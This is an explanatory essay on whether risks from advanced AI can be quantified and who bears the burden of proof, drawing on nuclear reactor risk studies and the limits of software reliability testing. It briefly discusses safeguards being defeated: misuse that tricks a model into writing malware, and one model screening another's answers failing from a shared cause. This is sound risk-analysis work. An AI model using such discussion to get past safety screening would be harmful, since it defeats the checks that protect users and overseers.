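# Can the Risks of Complex AI Systems Be Quantified, and Who Must Prove Them Safe or Unsafe?

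## What a risk estimate claims and what a burden of proof is

Quantitative risk assessment estimates, in numbers, how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Engineers and regulators use it for nuclear plants and aircraft, and banks use it for financial losses. Researchers are now trying to extend it to advanced AI, especially general-purpose systems such as large language models, which can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained for. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks the companies that sign it to model the systemic risks these systems pose.

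Two disputes have come with the method. The first is whether systems this complex allow a numerical estimate precise enough to act on. The second is about who has to prove what. Companies and researchers often propose an engineering approach meant to keep a system safe, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a training method that makes a model follow instructions. Here, "designers" means the people who propose such an approach, and "critics" means the people who say it will not suffice. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, someone still has to decide whether to build or release the system, and that decision depends on which side had to prove its case.

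### Risk, probability and complexity

Risk analysts distinguish a hazard, which is a source of harm, from risk, which also includes how likely the hazard is to do damage, and how much. In Kaplan and Garrick's example from *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the ocean is the same hazard for someone in a rowboat and for a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth, but the risk is very different. They defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table with one line for each scenario an analyst can think of, giving its probability and damage, and the risk is the whole table.

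They objected to the shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. Multiplication makes a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths equal to one certain death, and few people would prepare for the two the same way. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by referring only to a "combination" of probability and severity, in a passage quoted in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati).

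Engineers apply this idea in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) page *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* sets out the steps for a reactor. Analysts start with an initiating event, which disturbs the plant's normal operation. They draw a tree of what could follow, with a branch wherever a safety system works or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. A second diagram, the fault tree, traces how each safety system could fail. The analysts estimate the frequency of each sequence that ends in a damaged reactor core, then add up those frequencies. In later stages, they estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how it would affect people and land. This structure of steps is a risk model, with or without numbers in it.

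A calculation of this kind derives the behaviour of the whole system from the behaviour of its parts, and complexity makes this difficult. The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018) calls a system complex if knowledge of its individual components does not allow an accurate model of what the system will do.

Risks from systems that are complex in this sense can still be quantified. Road traffic is complex, yet an insurer can forecast next year's crashes fairly well by counting last year's. This works without understanding the parts, provided there is a reference class, a large set of similar past events from which to take a frequency. With advanced AI, both counting past events and reasoning from the parts are difficult. Touzet and colleagues note that historical data are lacking, and that developers do not assemble these systems from parts they designed.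 Developers use automatic optimisation to fit an enormous number of parameters to data, so nobody has a blueprint showing what each piece does.

### What "infeasible" can mean

People who call numerical risk estimates for AI infeasible may mean that nobody can produce a number, that nobody can produce a precise one, or that nobody can check it afterwards. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

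Zanotti and colleagues come closest to saying that the risks cannot be quantified. They describe "severe uncertainty", in which people may be able to list the possible outcomes but cannot attach meaningful probabilities to them. They grant that anyone can foresee that someone will trick a general-purpose model into writing malware, but they do not see how to give that event a probability before the model is in wide use.

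Whether this is right depends on what a probability is. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, from probability, which they treat as a degree of belief. To give degrees of belief a scale, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They define a probability of 0.632 as the confidence you would have that a coupon drawn blindly will be numbered 632 or lower. You can then put a probability on any one-off event by comparing your confidence in it with your confidence in a draw like this. On this view, we use probabilities because data are scarce, so a shortage of data doesn't prevent us from using them.

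If degrees of belief count, the claim that nobody can produce a number is almost always false, because anyone can name the odds at which they would bet on the malware scenario. But the figure may not mean much. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probability, but for a new kind of system there is no agreed procedure for turning thin evidence into one figure, and specialists who have read the same papers may differ a great deal.

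Imprecision is a less serious objection, and analysts can address it by stating a range instead of a single value, or by putting a probability distribution over the probability itself. Even a wide range can settle a decision if all of it lies on one side of the decision threshold. How far a range can be trusted depends on where the uncertainty comes from. NRC guidance divides uncertainty that stems from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values put into the calculation, such as how often a valve sticks. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the calculation has the right structure. Completeness uncertainty concerns scenarios that nobody thought to include. Ranges are best suited to parameter uncertainty and least suited to completeness uncertainty.

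Kaplan and Garrick addressed the completeness problem because critics had raised it against the first large reactor assessment. The critics argued that a finite analysis cannot list every possible accident, and that the accidents to worry about are the ones it leaves out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this as a limit of the method but not as an argument against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. They also proposed adding an "other" line to the table for unlisted accidents. Analysts would estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, using the fact that no unlisted accident had happened yet.

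Both replies have limits. Every option has gaps, but they are smaller for a familiar technology than for a new one. A clean record is also more informative the longer it is. Decades of operation at many plants provide a fair amount of evidence about unlisted accidents, while a few months' use of a new AI model provides little. Even a long record helps estimate only how often an unlisted accident happens, not how bad it would be, and the table needs both figures.

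Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, sketch a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In their illustration, the developer has to argue that the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million. No one can confirm such a figure by waiting to see how often these events happen. People can check parts of the argument, such as whether a safeguard fails as rarely as its makers claim, or whether the forecasters who supplied a probability did well on earlier questions. Even if every part passes, the figure may still be wrong, because the way the parts fit together is itself an assumption.

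### Estimates, bounds and rankings

A point estimate is a single best figure for the risk. An upper bound is the weaker claim that the risk is no higher than some level, usually with a stated confidence. A ranking is the claim that one option is riskier than another, and it need not include a figure for either. Complexity may make one of these impossible to establish without ruling out another, as a small calculation can show.

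Suppose a system meets 10 triggering events a year, say attempts by users to obtain dangerous instructions. A safeguard fails against 1% of them, and 10% of the failures lead to harm. The estimate is

10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 harms a year,

or one harm in a century.

Now suppose each factor could be ten times higher or lower. There may be from 1 to 100 attempts, the safeguard may fail in 0.1% to 10% of cases, and the chance that a failure does harm may be from 1% to 100%. Because the factors multiply, their errors add on a logarithmic scale, on which a factor of ten is one unit. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, because some guesses may be too high and others too low. The usual rule is to add the squares of the errors and take the square root: √(1² + 1² + 1²) = √3, or about 1.73 units. The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 54 (10^1.73) either way, from one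 harm in some 5,400 years to roughly one every two years.

If the errors are all in the same direction, they don't cancel, and the result is uncertain by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times in either direction. The range then runs from one harm in 100,000 years to ten harms a year. This can easily happen. For example, an analyst who underrates the skill of attackers will guess too low on all three factors, because skilled attackers try more often, get past the safeguard more often and do more with what they obtain.

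The events themselves can also be dependent. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time let through one attempt in 10,000 if they fail independently. If a single trick defeats both, the figure is closer to one in 100, which engineers call common-cause failure. Touzet and colleagues give a related example from phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords. The attackers learn from their first hundred failures, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will understate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

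Given these doubts, the point estimate of 0.01 seems unreliable, but a bound may still hold. If the operator has a reliable count of 10 attempts a year, and each can cause at most one harm, then there are at most 10 harms a year, however little anyone understands about the safeguard. That bound is safe but nearly useless, and the task is to tighten it without relying on the doubtful factors. Kaplan and Garrick prefer a bound with a stated level of confidence. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that damage of a given size occurs no more often than a given rate. Such a bound is unreliable if the probability distribution used to calculate it is unreliable.

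Rankings are even more reliable when the options share the same unknowns. If a second design has the same users and possible harms as the first, but its safeguard fails a tenth as often, it carries a tenth of the risk, and the uncertain figures for attempts and consequences cancel out. Reactor analysts used "relative risk" in this way when they had little confidence in their absolute figures. Kaplan and Garrick thought the notion awkward and wanted the full uncertainty of both designs shown side by side. They also found that ranking can fail even when the numbers are sound. If one design has frequent small accidents and the other has rare large ones, they can't be ranked until someone decides how much worse a large accident is.

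Touzet and colleagues favour at least some quantification of AI risk, partly because it lets decision-makers compare scenarios and see which step most needs a safeguard. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially when the numbers look precise. Quoting a figure of 0.01 without the factor of 54 or 1,000 encourages that mistake.

### Burden, standard and default

The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if there is none. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. The default is what happens until someone meets the burden, whether that is building, deploying or waiting.

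These terms come from the courts. A court that cannot search for the facts itself relies on the parties to bring evidence, and according to *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, the burden rule divides that task between them. If the plaintiff has the burden and no one brings evidence, the plaintiff loses. A separate rule sets how convinced the court must be, which is "more likely than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones. The burden can also be split. In some US jurisdictions, according to *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who claims self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove it. O'Connor (1993), writing for the US Supreme Court, described a tie-breaking rule that the Department of Labor applied to certain benefits claims, under which the claimant won when the evidence was evenly balanced.

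American drug law changed these settings at different times. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that under the 1906 act, anyone could sell a drug without first submitting information, and the government had to show that a label was false and misleading to take the drug off the market. A 1912 amendment covered false claims of a cure but required the government to prove intent to defraud. In one case, the government presented the death certificates of diabetics who had taken Banbar, a horsetail extract, but the jury still found for the seller.

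In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed 107 people, Congress shifted the burden of proof to manufacturers, who now had to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. The default still favoured them. Clarke's *50 Years Ago* explains that a company could start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days of the filing. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of European children, stayed off the US market because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, judged the company's data incomplete and refused to approve it. In 1962 Congress kept the burden on manufacturers but changed the standard of proof and the default. Manufacturers had to show effectiveness as well as safety, with adequate and well-controlled studies, and could not sell a drug until the FDA had actively approved it.

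The safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe resembles the 1962 rule. The developer argues first, and reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

People easily confuse a risk threshold with the standard of proof. The threshold is the level of risk above which an activity is not allowed, and the standard is how sure someone must be that the risk is above or below that level. Say a regulator sets the threshold for the system in the example at 0.1 harms a year. The estimate of 0.01 is well below that, but the range with independent errors, about 0.0002 to 0.54, includes it. Designers who had to show that the whole range is below the threshold would lose, and so would critics who had to show that it is all above. Under a standard of "more likely than not", the designers would win whichever side had the burden of proof.

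## Nuclear reactors: the first large probabilistic assessment

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. SaferAI, a research organisation that builds numerical models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, treats it as a precedent, an imperfect first estimate that the nuclear industry went on to improve. Someone sceptical of quantifying AI risk can reply that the NRC withdrew its support for the study's main risk estimate within four years.

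### Why physical barriers stopped being enough

Until the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, licensed reactors without calculating probabilities. Engineers chose a set of "credible" accidents, such as the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and designed the plant to withstand them. The last line of defence was the containment building, a nearly leaktight shell around the reactor. If the containment always held, even the worst accident would release almost no radioactive material, and nobody needed to know how often such accidents would happen.

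According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, a 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory gave the AEC an estimate of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage for a worst-case accident. The AEC polled experts and put the probability of such an accident at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that no one would ever know the exact figure. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that some of the experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that such a number could be found.

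A 1965 update raised the worst case to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown. The AEC looked for a reassuring probability to set beside this figure and obtained two estimates. One, based on scanty operating data, was that a major accident could happen as often as once in 500 reactor-years. The other, based on both data and judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC published neither the update nor the probabilities.

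In 1966, during the licensing of two large plants, reviewers realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. Someone joked that it would keep going to China, and the problem became known as the China syndrome. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later said that reactor safety became "'probabilistic,' not 'deterministic.'" By his account, the industry could no longer argue that a disaster was impossible, and had to argue that it was too improbable to matter.

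Making that argument required a number, and pressure grew on the AEC to supply one. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements, saying they were not credible, and by 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency was demanding reasons. A senator and an antinuclear lawyer wanted the unpublished update. The designers' side therefore had to produce its evidence first, but the default still favoured that side, because the AEC kept processing dozens of licence applications without an estimate it was willing to publish.

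The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to lead the new study. He warned that the result would lack precision. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million.

### A small tree with numbers

Rasmussen's team combined event trees, which follow a mishap forward to its possible outcomes, with fault trees, which trace the failure of a safety system back to its causes. Whole emergency cooling systems had hardly ever failed, so the team could seldom look up their failure rates. But it had data on pumps, valves and operator mistakes, and a fault tree combines these into an estimate of how often the whole system fails.

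Here is a miniature version with invented numbers. A small pipe leak occurs once in 100 years of operation. The emergency cooling system then has to replace the lost water. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both feed through a single valve. Each pump fails to start 1% of the time, the valve sticks 0.09% of the time, and an operator wrongly switches the system off 0.1% of the time.

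The fault tree combines these with "and" and "or". The pumps cause a system failure only if the first *and* the second fail, so their probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The system fails if the pumps *or* the valve *or* the operator fails, and for rare faults adding their probabilities is accurate enough: 0.0001 + 0.0009 + 0.001 = 0.002.

This result goes into the event tree. Suppose that in nine out of ten core melts, the containment keeps in most of the radioactivity.

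| Emergency cooling | Containment | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| works (0.998) | not needed | 0.00998 | leak, no damage to the core |
| fails (0.002) | holds (0.9) | 0.000018 | core melts, small release |
| fails (0.002) | fails (0.1) | 0.000002 | core melts, large release |

The last two rows add up to 0.00002, or one core melt in 50,000 years. Suppose a large pipe ruptures once in 10,000 years, but leaves so little time that emergency cooling fails in 2% of cases. That gives one melt in 500,000 years. The large rupture, which the designers had planned for, contributes a tenth as much to the risk as the small leak because small leaks are more common.

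The real study produced a similar surprise. Rasmussen's team calculated that a core melt would happen about once in 20,000 reactor-years, some 50 times more often than the one in a million that officials had usually quoted. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1-in-200 chance each year. Wellock recounts that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break. But the team thought that the most likely core melt would kill no one, and that an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths would happen at one of the 100 plants about once in a million years.

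### Failures that share a cause

The calculation for the two pumps left out common-cause failure. Bartel's example is two pumps that fail because someone maintained both incorrectly. Engineers often account for this by assigning a fraction of each component's failures to causes that disable every copy at once. If that fraction is 10% and each pump fails with probability 0.01, a shared cause disables both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Separate faults, which now disable each pump with probability 0.009, disable both with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the original 0.0001.

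A third pump would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, it would cut the chance of losing all of them from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But the shared cause would disable the third pump along with the other two, so the chance stays at about one in 1,000. To reduce it, the designer has to address the shared cause, for instance by using different makes of pump or different maintenance crews.

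A dispute over reactor shutdown systems that began in 1969 showed how much an estimate can depend on whether redundant parts fail independently. The manufacturer General Electric put the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. AEC staff put the unreliability of the shutdown system at one in 1,000. They pointed to causes that can disable redundant parts together, such as a manufacturing defect that had already disabled the shutdown relays of a West German reactor. Hanauer called the company's figure "nonsense". Nobody could have confirmed it by observation, but the West German incident was enough to discredit the assumption of independence behind it.

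When data were lacking, Rasmussen's team sometimes estimated the probability that parts would fail together from a shared cause by using two bounds. The lower bound assumed that the parts failed independently, and the upper bound assumed that they always failed together. The team took the square root of the product of the two, although no engineering principle requires the true value to lie in the middle. For the two pumps, this gives √(0.0001 × 0.01) = 0.001, which is close to the result above only because that calculation assumed 10%.

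### The review and the partial withdrawal

Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine it. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Some of the study's errors, such as its weak treatment of failures with a shared cause, made reactors look safer than they were. Others made them look more dangerous. For example, the calculation gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency. The reviewers were sure only that Rasmussen's team had set the error range too narrow by claiming to be right within a factor of five, but they had no better figure to offer.

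The reviewers also found specific mistakes. The team had studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without widening the uncertainty, although many of those lacked an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of one kind of meltdown tenfold. The team had also smoothed its results by adding to each release category 10% of its neighbours' probability. The reviewers called this "plain wrong", even though it made the risk look larger. They also did not believe that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In March 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had burned through cables serving several safety systems at once.

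Yet the reviewers called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, had even more confidence in the study. In its reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, EPRI estimated that the study understated the risk by a factor of four at most, and thought it more likely that the study overstated the risk.

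In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, the part most people had read, and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. That estimate was the basis for the claim in the 1975 press release that other human activities were 10,000 times more likely to produce fatal accidents. In the same statement the commissioners supported wider use of probabilistic assessment. They told staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, but allowed their use in comparing alternative designs. The *New York Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", while the agency, summarizing a reply to a letter that month, wrote that the NRC "has not withdrawn support of WASH-1400". Both were partly right, because the NRC had stopped relying on the estimate of overall risk but still accepted the study's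 probabilities for comparisons.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Pumps in the secondary cooling loop had stopped, and the backup pumps delivered no water because of an earlier maintenance error. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it then stuck open while an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators cut back the emergency supply because they were misled about how much water the reactor held. Little radioactivity reached the public.

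The accident combined a small loss of coolant with human error, a type of accident Rasmussen's team had ranked high. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation still did not reflect that ranking. Regulators returned to the method after the accident, which Wellock credits with bringing the study's findings into NRC rules.

The accident gave less support to the study's absolute estimate of how often reactor cores would melt. If American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then, a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years implied only a 2% chance of a melt in that time. At the pessimistic end of the team's range, one per 4,000, the chance was about 10%. A single accident cannot establish which rate was right, but it gave no evidence that the study had exaggerated the danger.

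### Calculated and observed frequencies

The NRC later adopted a goal of no more than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A plant's own assessment determines whether it meets this goal on paper, and such assessments can produce much lower figures. When the NRC published calculated frequencies for five plants in 1990, it advised caution with any value below one per 100,000 reactor-years, because the analysts might have left events out.

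On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan off from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed knocked out all but one of the site's emergency diesel generators. Three reactor cores melted. Three Mile Island and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 bring the total to five. The world's commercial power reactors had by then run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, so one core had melted for every 2,900 reactor-years. That rate is about seven times the 1975 estimate and more than three times the NRC's goal.

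Whether this refutes the estimate depends on how one counts the meltdowns. At one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number in 14,500 reactor-years is about 0.7, and the chance of five or more independent melts is roughly one in a thousand. But the three at Fukushima had the same cause, so they are closer to one event than to three, and Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design unlike any in the American study. Counting Fukushima once and excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more is about one in six. American water-cooled power reactors, the type Rasmussen's team studied, have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, when the estimate implied 0.25. Half a century of experience is therefore compatible with the 1975 figure and also with a rate several times higher.

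Fukushima also shows how a risk calculation can go wrong even when its list of accidents is good. Bartel notes that WASH-1400 had already identified loss of outside power followed by a station-wide blackout as an important accident sequence. But planners in Japan had prepared the site for a much lower tsunami than the one that caused the blackout, and once the site flooded, neither the generators nor the reactors were independent of one another.

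### Accidents that nobody lists

Rasmussen's team conceded that there was no way to prove they had covered every accident sequence, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total risk much. Lewis and colleagues agreed that a complete list was "conceptually impossible" and said an assessment should aim to show that the omissions are small. They also asked whether reactors were too complex for the method ever to give usable estimates. They considered this a practical question rather than one of principle, and could not agree on the answer. Some were reassured that in three years no one had found a new sequence that doubled or tripled the risk. The physicist Frank von Hippel dissented, doubting that anyone could be highly confident, for so complex a system, that the sum of all known and unknown sequences was well below the limit that operating experience had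 already set.

The sociologist Charles Perrow turned this doubt into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He classified technologies by their interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see as they happen. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to work out what is happening. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that no one foresaw. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds more parts and possible interactions. Better management may not help either,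 because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict obedience to a central plan, and Perrow thought no organisation could provide both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

Lewis and colleagues had considered something similar, failures in several places that no single event had triggered. They answered that once an analyst has thought of such a combination, it can be added to the tree like any other. This is true, but it doesn't address Perrow's point, which was about the combinations nobody thinks of. However, Perrow doesn't say how often normal accidents should occur. His theory would fit one every 100 reactor-years or one every 100,000, and those rates would justify very different policies.

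His main example is also disputed. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a similar reactor, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in memos that this could uncover a core, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Andrew Hopkins therefore argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain the accident better than unforeseeable complexity does.

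Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, makes a different objection. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen when every part works as specified. One of her examples is a computer-controlled chemical reactor. The programmers were told that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave all the controls where they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just released catalyst into the reactor and was starting to increase the cooling water when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. As programmed, the computer left the controls where they were. The cooling water was barely flowing, so the reactor's contents overheated and discharged into the air.

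A fault tree built from component failure rates has no entry for this accident, because nothing broke. Analysts could add a branch for it if they thought of it, but they would need to know how often an alarm coincides with that moment in the process, not how often a component fails. The flaw is in the design, so the accident happens every time the two coincide. Leveson concludes that reliability and safety are different properties, and that analysts should look for cases where giving a command at the wrong time, or not giving it, would be dangerous. Her method, STPA, does this without assigning probabilities.

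### The replies

One reply came from Berkeley researchers who studied organisations that run hazardous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, describes how these organisations combine central control with local discretion, which Perrow had thought impossible. In routine work, people follow the hierarchy and the rulebook. When the pace rises, authority passes to whoever has the relevant skill, whatever their rank, and in an emergency crews switch to responses they have rehearsed. Constant training and rewards for reporting mistakes keep small errors from building up.

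This shows that good organisation can make complex systems much safer, but it is hard to say how much, because the researchers studied organisations chosen for their good records. Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent record. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, thought to have been a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sent pilots to their nuclear-armed interceptors.

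The defence of quantification rests on how engineers used the numbers. Because WASH-1400's assumptions were written down, reviewers could find the two-reactor extrapolation and the faulty smoothing, although they complained that the report made this far harder than it should have been. They could not have checked the AEC's earlier poll of experts in this way. After the reviewers identified the weak points, researchers began separate studies of fires, earthquakes and human error. In 1988 the NRC issued a rule on station blackouts. Even Lochbaum (2017), a critic of the industry, describes in *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, how plants use the assessments to decide which components to inspect and test most.

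Robert Budnitz, one of the seven reviewers, said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He was not impartial, since he had helped to run the NRC's research programme, but he had also signed the 1978 criticism. If he is right, complexity caused fewer omissions from the list of accidents than critics had feared, and the frequencies were more uncertain than the list.

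### What carries over to AI

Some of this transfers easily to AI. A developer can write down each step by which a model might contribute to harm, so that outsiders can challenge each assumption separately. The calculation for the pumps applies to any pair of safeguards. A developer that uses one language model to answer requests and a second, trained on similar data, to screen the answers should expect some inputs to defeat both.

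The conditions that made the reactor estimate possible are harder to reproduce for AI. Rasmussen's team could read the reactors' drawings, and the designs would stay much the same for decades. Even so, reviewers objected when the team applied the results for two reactors to others of the same general type. AI developers replace their models within months, so an assessment of one version may be of little use in judging the next.

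The team also had failure data on pumps and valves, which had long been used in other industries. The reviewers accepted these data as the best available but warned that conditions inside a damaged reactor might be different. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates. Developers can test how often a safeguard fails, but as Touzet and colleagues point out, behaviour in the laboratory is a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. People who misuse a model also adapt to its safeguards, so a failure rate measured last month may already be too low.

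The list of reactor accidents stayed manageable partly because a large release of radioactive material could happen only if the fuel melted. Analysts could therefore work backwards from melting to its possible causes. Researchers know of no single event that must precede every serious harm from AI. This makes a list of AI scenarios harder to complete, and a missing scenario could carry more risk than all the listed ones combined.

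Reactor analysts could check their estimates against operating experience. By 1975, American commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out the highest meltdown rates. General-purpose AI models have only a short record, and much of it comes from systems weaker than those now being assessed.

Reactor safety has always depended on more than probabilities. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine probabilistic estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. The estimate had made a meltdown so soon look unlikely, but when one happened at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept most of the radioactivity inside. Touzet and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give such strong guarantees for AI models, because nobody understands well enough how the models work. An AI developer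 that relied on a calculated probability would therefore depend on it more heavily than reactor operators did.

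## Flight-control software: what testing can and cannot establish

Reactor analysts built up their estimates from the failure rates of parts, because whole safety systems had hardly ever failed. Software can instead be tested by running the finished program many times and counting the failures, without looking inside. This seems well suited to AI models, since nobody understands their insides well. But Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that such testing can never confirm the very low failure rates that people demand of life-critical systems, such as the computer that flies an aircraft.

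### A million years of testing

Software faults are there from the start, unlike those a pump develops through wear, and a program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time. A program can still have a failure probability because, as Butler and Finelli explained, its inputs are random. Nobody can predict the exact sensor readings that a flight computer will receive, so nobody can predict when they will trigger a fault. If each input triggers a failure with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

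Designers of life-critical systems have traditionally aimed for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. Take one in a billion for a 10-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is 10 hours divided by one billionth, or 10 billion hours. A test that runs until the first failure would then last, on average:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
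|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought test budgets would rarely cover more than 10 copies. Even the 114-year figure is optimistic, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

### What a clean record supports

Testers usually hope to see no failures at all. Suppose that n trials are independent and that each fails with the same probability p. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

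(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. If it were any higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. The same claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 clean trials. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule in hours for software that runs continuously. The flight-control requirement allows one failure in 10 billion hours, so supporting it at 95% confidence would take 30 billion hours without a failure. The rule gives only an upper bound, so a tester cannot tell from the record whether the true failure probability is far lower.

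Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini approached the problem through degrees of belief in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked how confident a person should be that a program will keep working after it has run for t hours without a failure. Suppose the person starts with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. At a given rate, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt). Averaging over all the rates, the chance of s more clean hours is

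∫e^(−λ(t+s))dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λt)dλ = t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without a failure. For the chance of failure in the next 10 hours to be one in a billion, t has to be about 10 billion hours, the same figure as in the NASA table.

A person who starts with more confidence needs less testing. An engineer who trusts the development team might begin as if she had already seen b hours without a failure, and b is then added to t. But if she tests for one year, or 8,760 hours, and wants a total of 10 billion, her initial trust has to be worth 9,999,991,240 hours. Almost all of the total then comes from the belief she started with.

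### Debugging trends and independent versions

Engineers have tried to learn more from a short test by using reliability-growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again, and the time between failures usually lengthens. The models extrapolate this trend.

Butler and Finelli tried this on published data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth, and on the fitted line each fix cut it by a factor of about four. At 10 inputs a second, a 10-hour flight has 360,000 inputs, so the requirement is about three failures per million billion inputs. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would meet the requirement. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it. For the other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and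 680,000 years.

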